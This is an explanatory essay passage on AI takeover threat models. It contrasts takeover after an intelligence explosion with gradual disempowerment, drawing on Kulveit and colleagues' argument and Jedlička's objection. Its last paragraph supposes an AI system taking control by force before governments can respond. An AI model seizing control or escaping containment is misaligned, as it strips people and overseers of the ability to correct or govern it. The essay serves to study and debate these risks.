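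An AI that gained power without an intelligence explosion would have a smaller advantage over people, so its takeover would be more likely to fail. Containment would be more likely to work, and people could see the danger coming as the AI's abilities grew. If progress was slow, several AIs might each become able to overpower humanity without being able to overpower one another. After an intelligence explosion, the AI's advantage could be much larger, and its abilities could change so much between two safety tests that the results of the first would poorly predict those of the second.

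### Losing control without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, the systems would no longer need people to do it, and people would have less power to influence them deliberately.

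In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI replaced most workers, that money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to serve ordinary consumers. The warning from falling wages could come late, since in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all.

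States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue can often ignore their citizens, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies might be able to do the same. If it also had automated police, it would have less to fear from protests, because it wouldn't depend on officers who might refuse to suppress them.

Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems created and spread most ideas, an ideology could flourish no matter how much it harmed people.

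Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever but have little influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people might be unable to afford food in a booming economy because AI-run businesses had outbid them for land and energy. Either outcome could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a process that involves many agents, with no single agent causing a defining event. No single system would rule, and people would have willingly accepted many of the steps, so this would not be a takeover in the usual sense. But if people could not reverse the result, they would still have lost control of their future.

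Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not stop AI from taking control even if they noticed it happening, because anyone who held back from using AI would be at a disadvantage. A company that kept human managers might lose customers to faster competitors, and a country that limited AI might fall behind its rivals. Companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

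Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income might not protect people, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Owning shares might not protect people either. English landowners began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful, but lost much of their power to entrepreneurs.

These replies show that each safeguard could fail, but not that all of them would. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such income. Norway is only a partial counterexample, though, because it still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

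Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory leaves out organised opposition. In his view, it includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, and it depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious conflict. People also act on what they expect. Customers who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect to lose control to AI might cause political upheaval long before AI could replace them.

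Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but the opposition could still lose. Strikes work because employers need workers, and AI would reduce that need. Opposition would therefore have its best chance early, while the economy and the state still depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can still intervene. They suggest restricting AI ownership of assets and tracking AI's share of the economy's income, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because breaking them would be so profitable.

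An intelligence explosion would leave much less time for opposition to form. It would also make human involvement a greater disadvantage. A company might keep a human manager who reduced its profits by 5%, but not one who made every decision take 100 times as long. If the explosion put one system far ahead of everyone else, that system might take control by force before governments had become dependent on AI.
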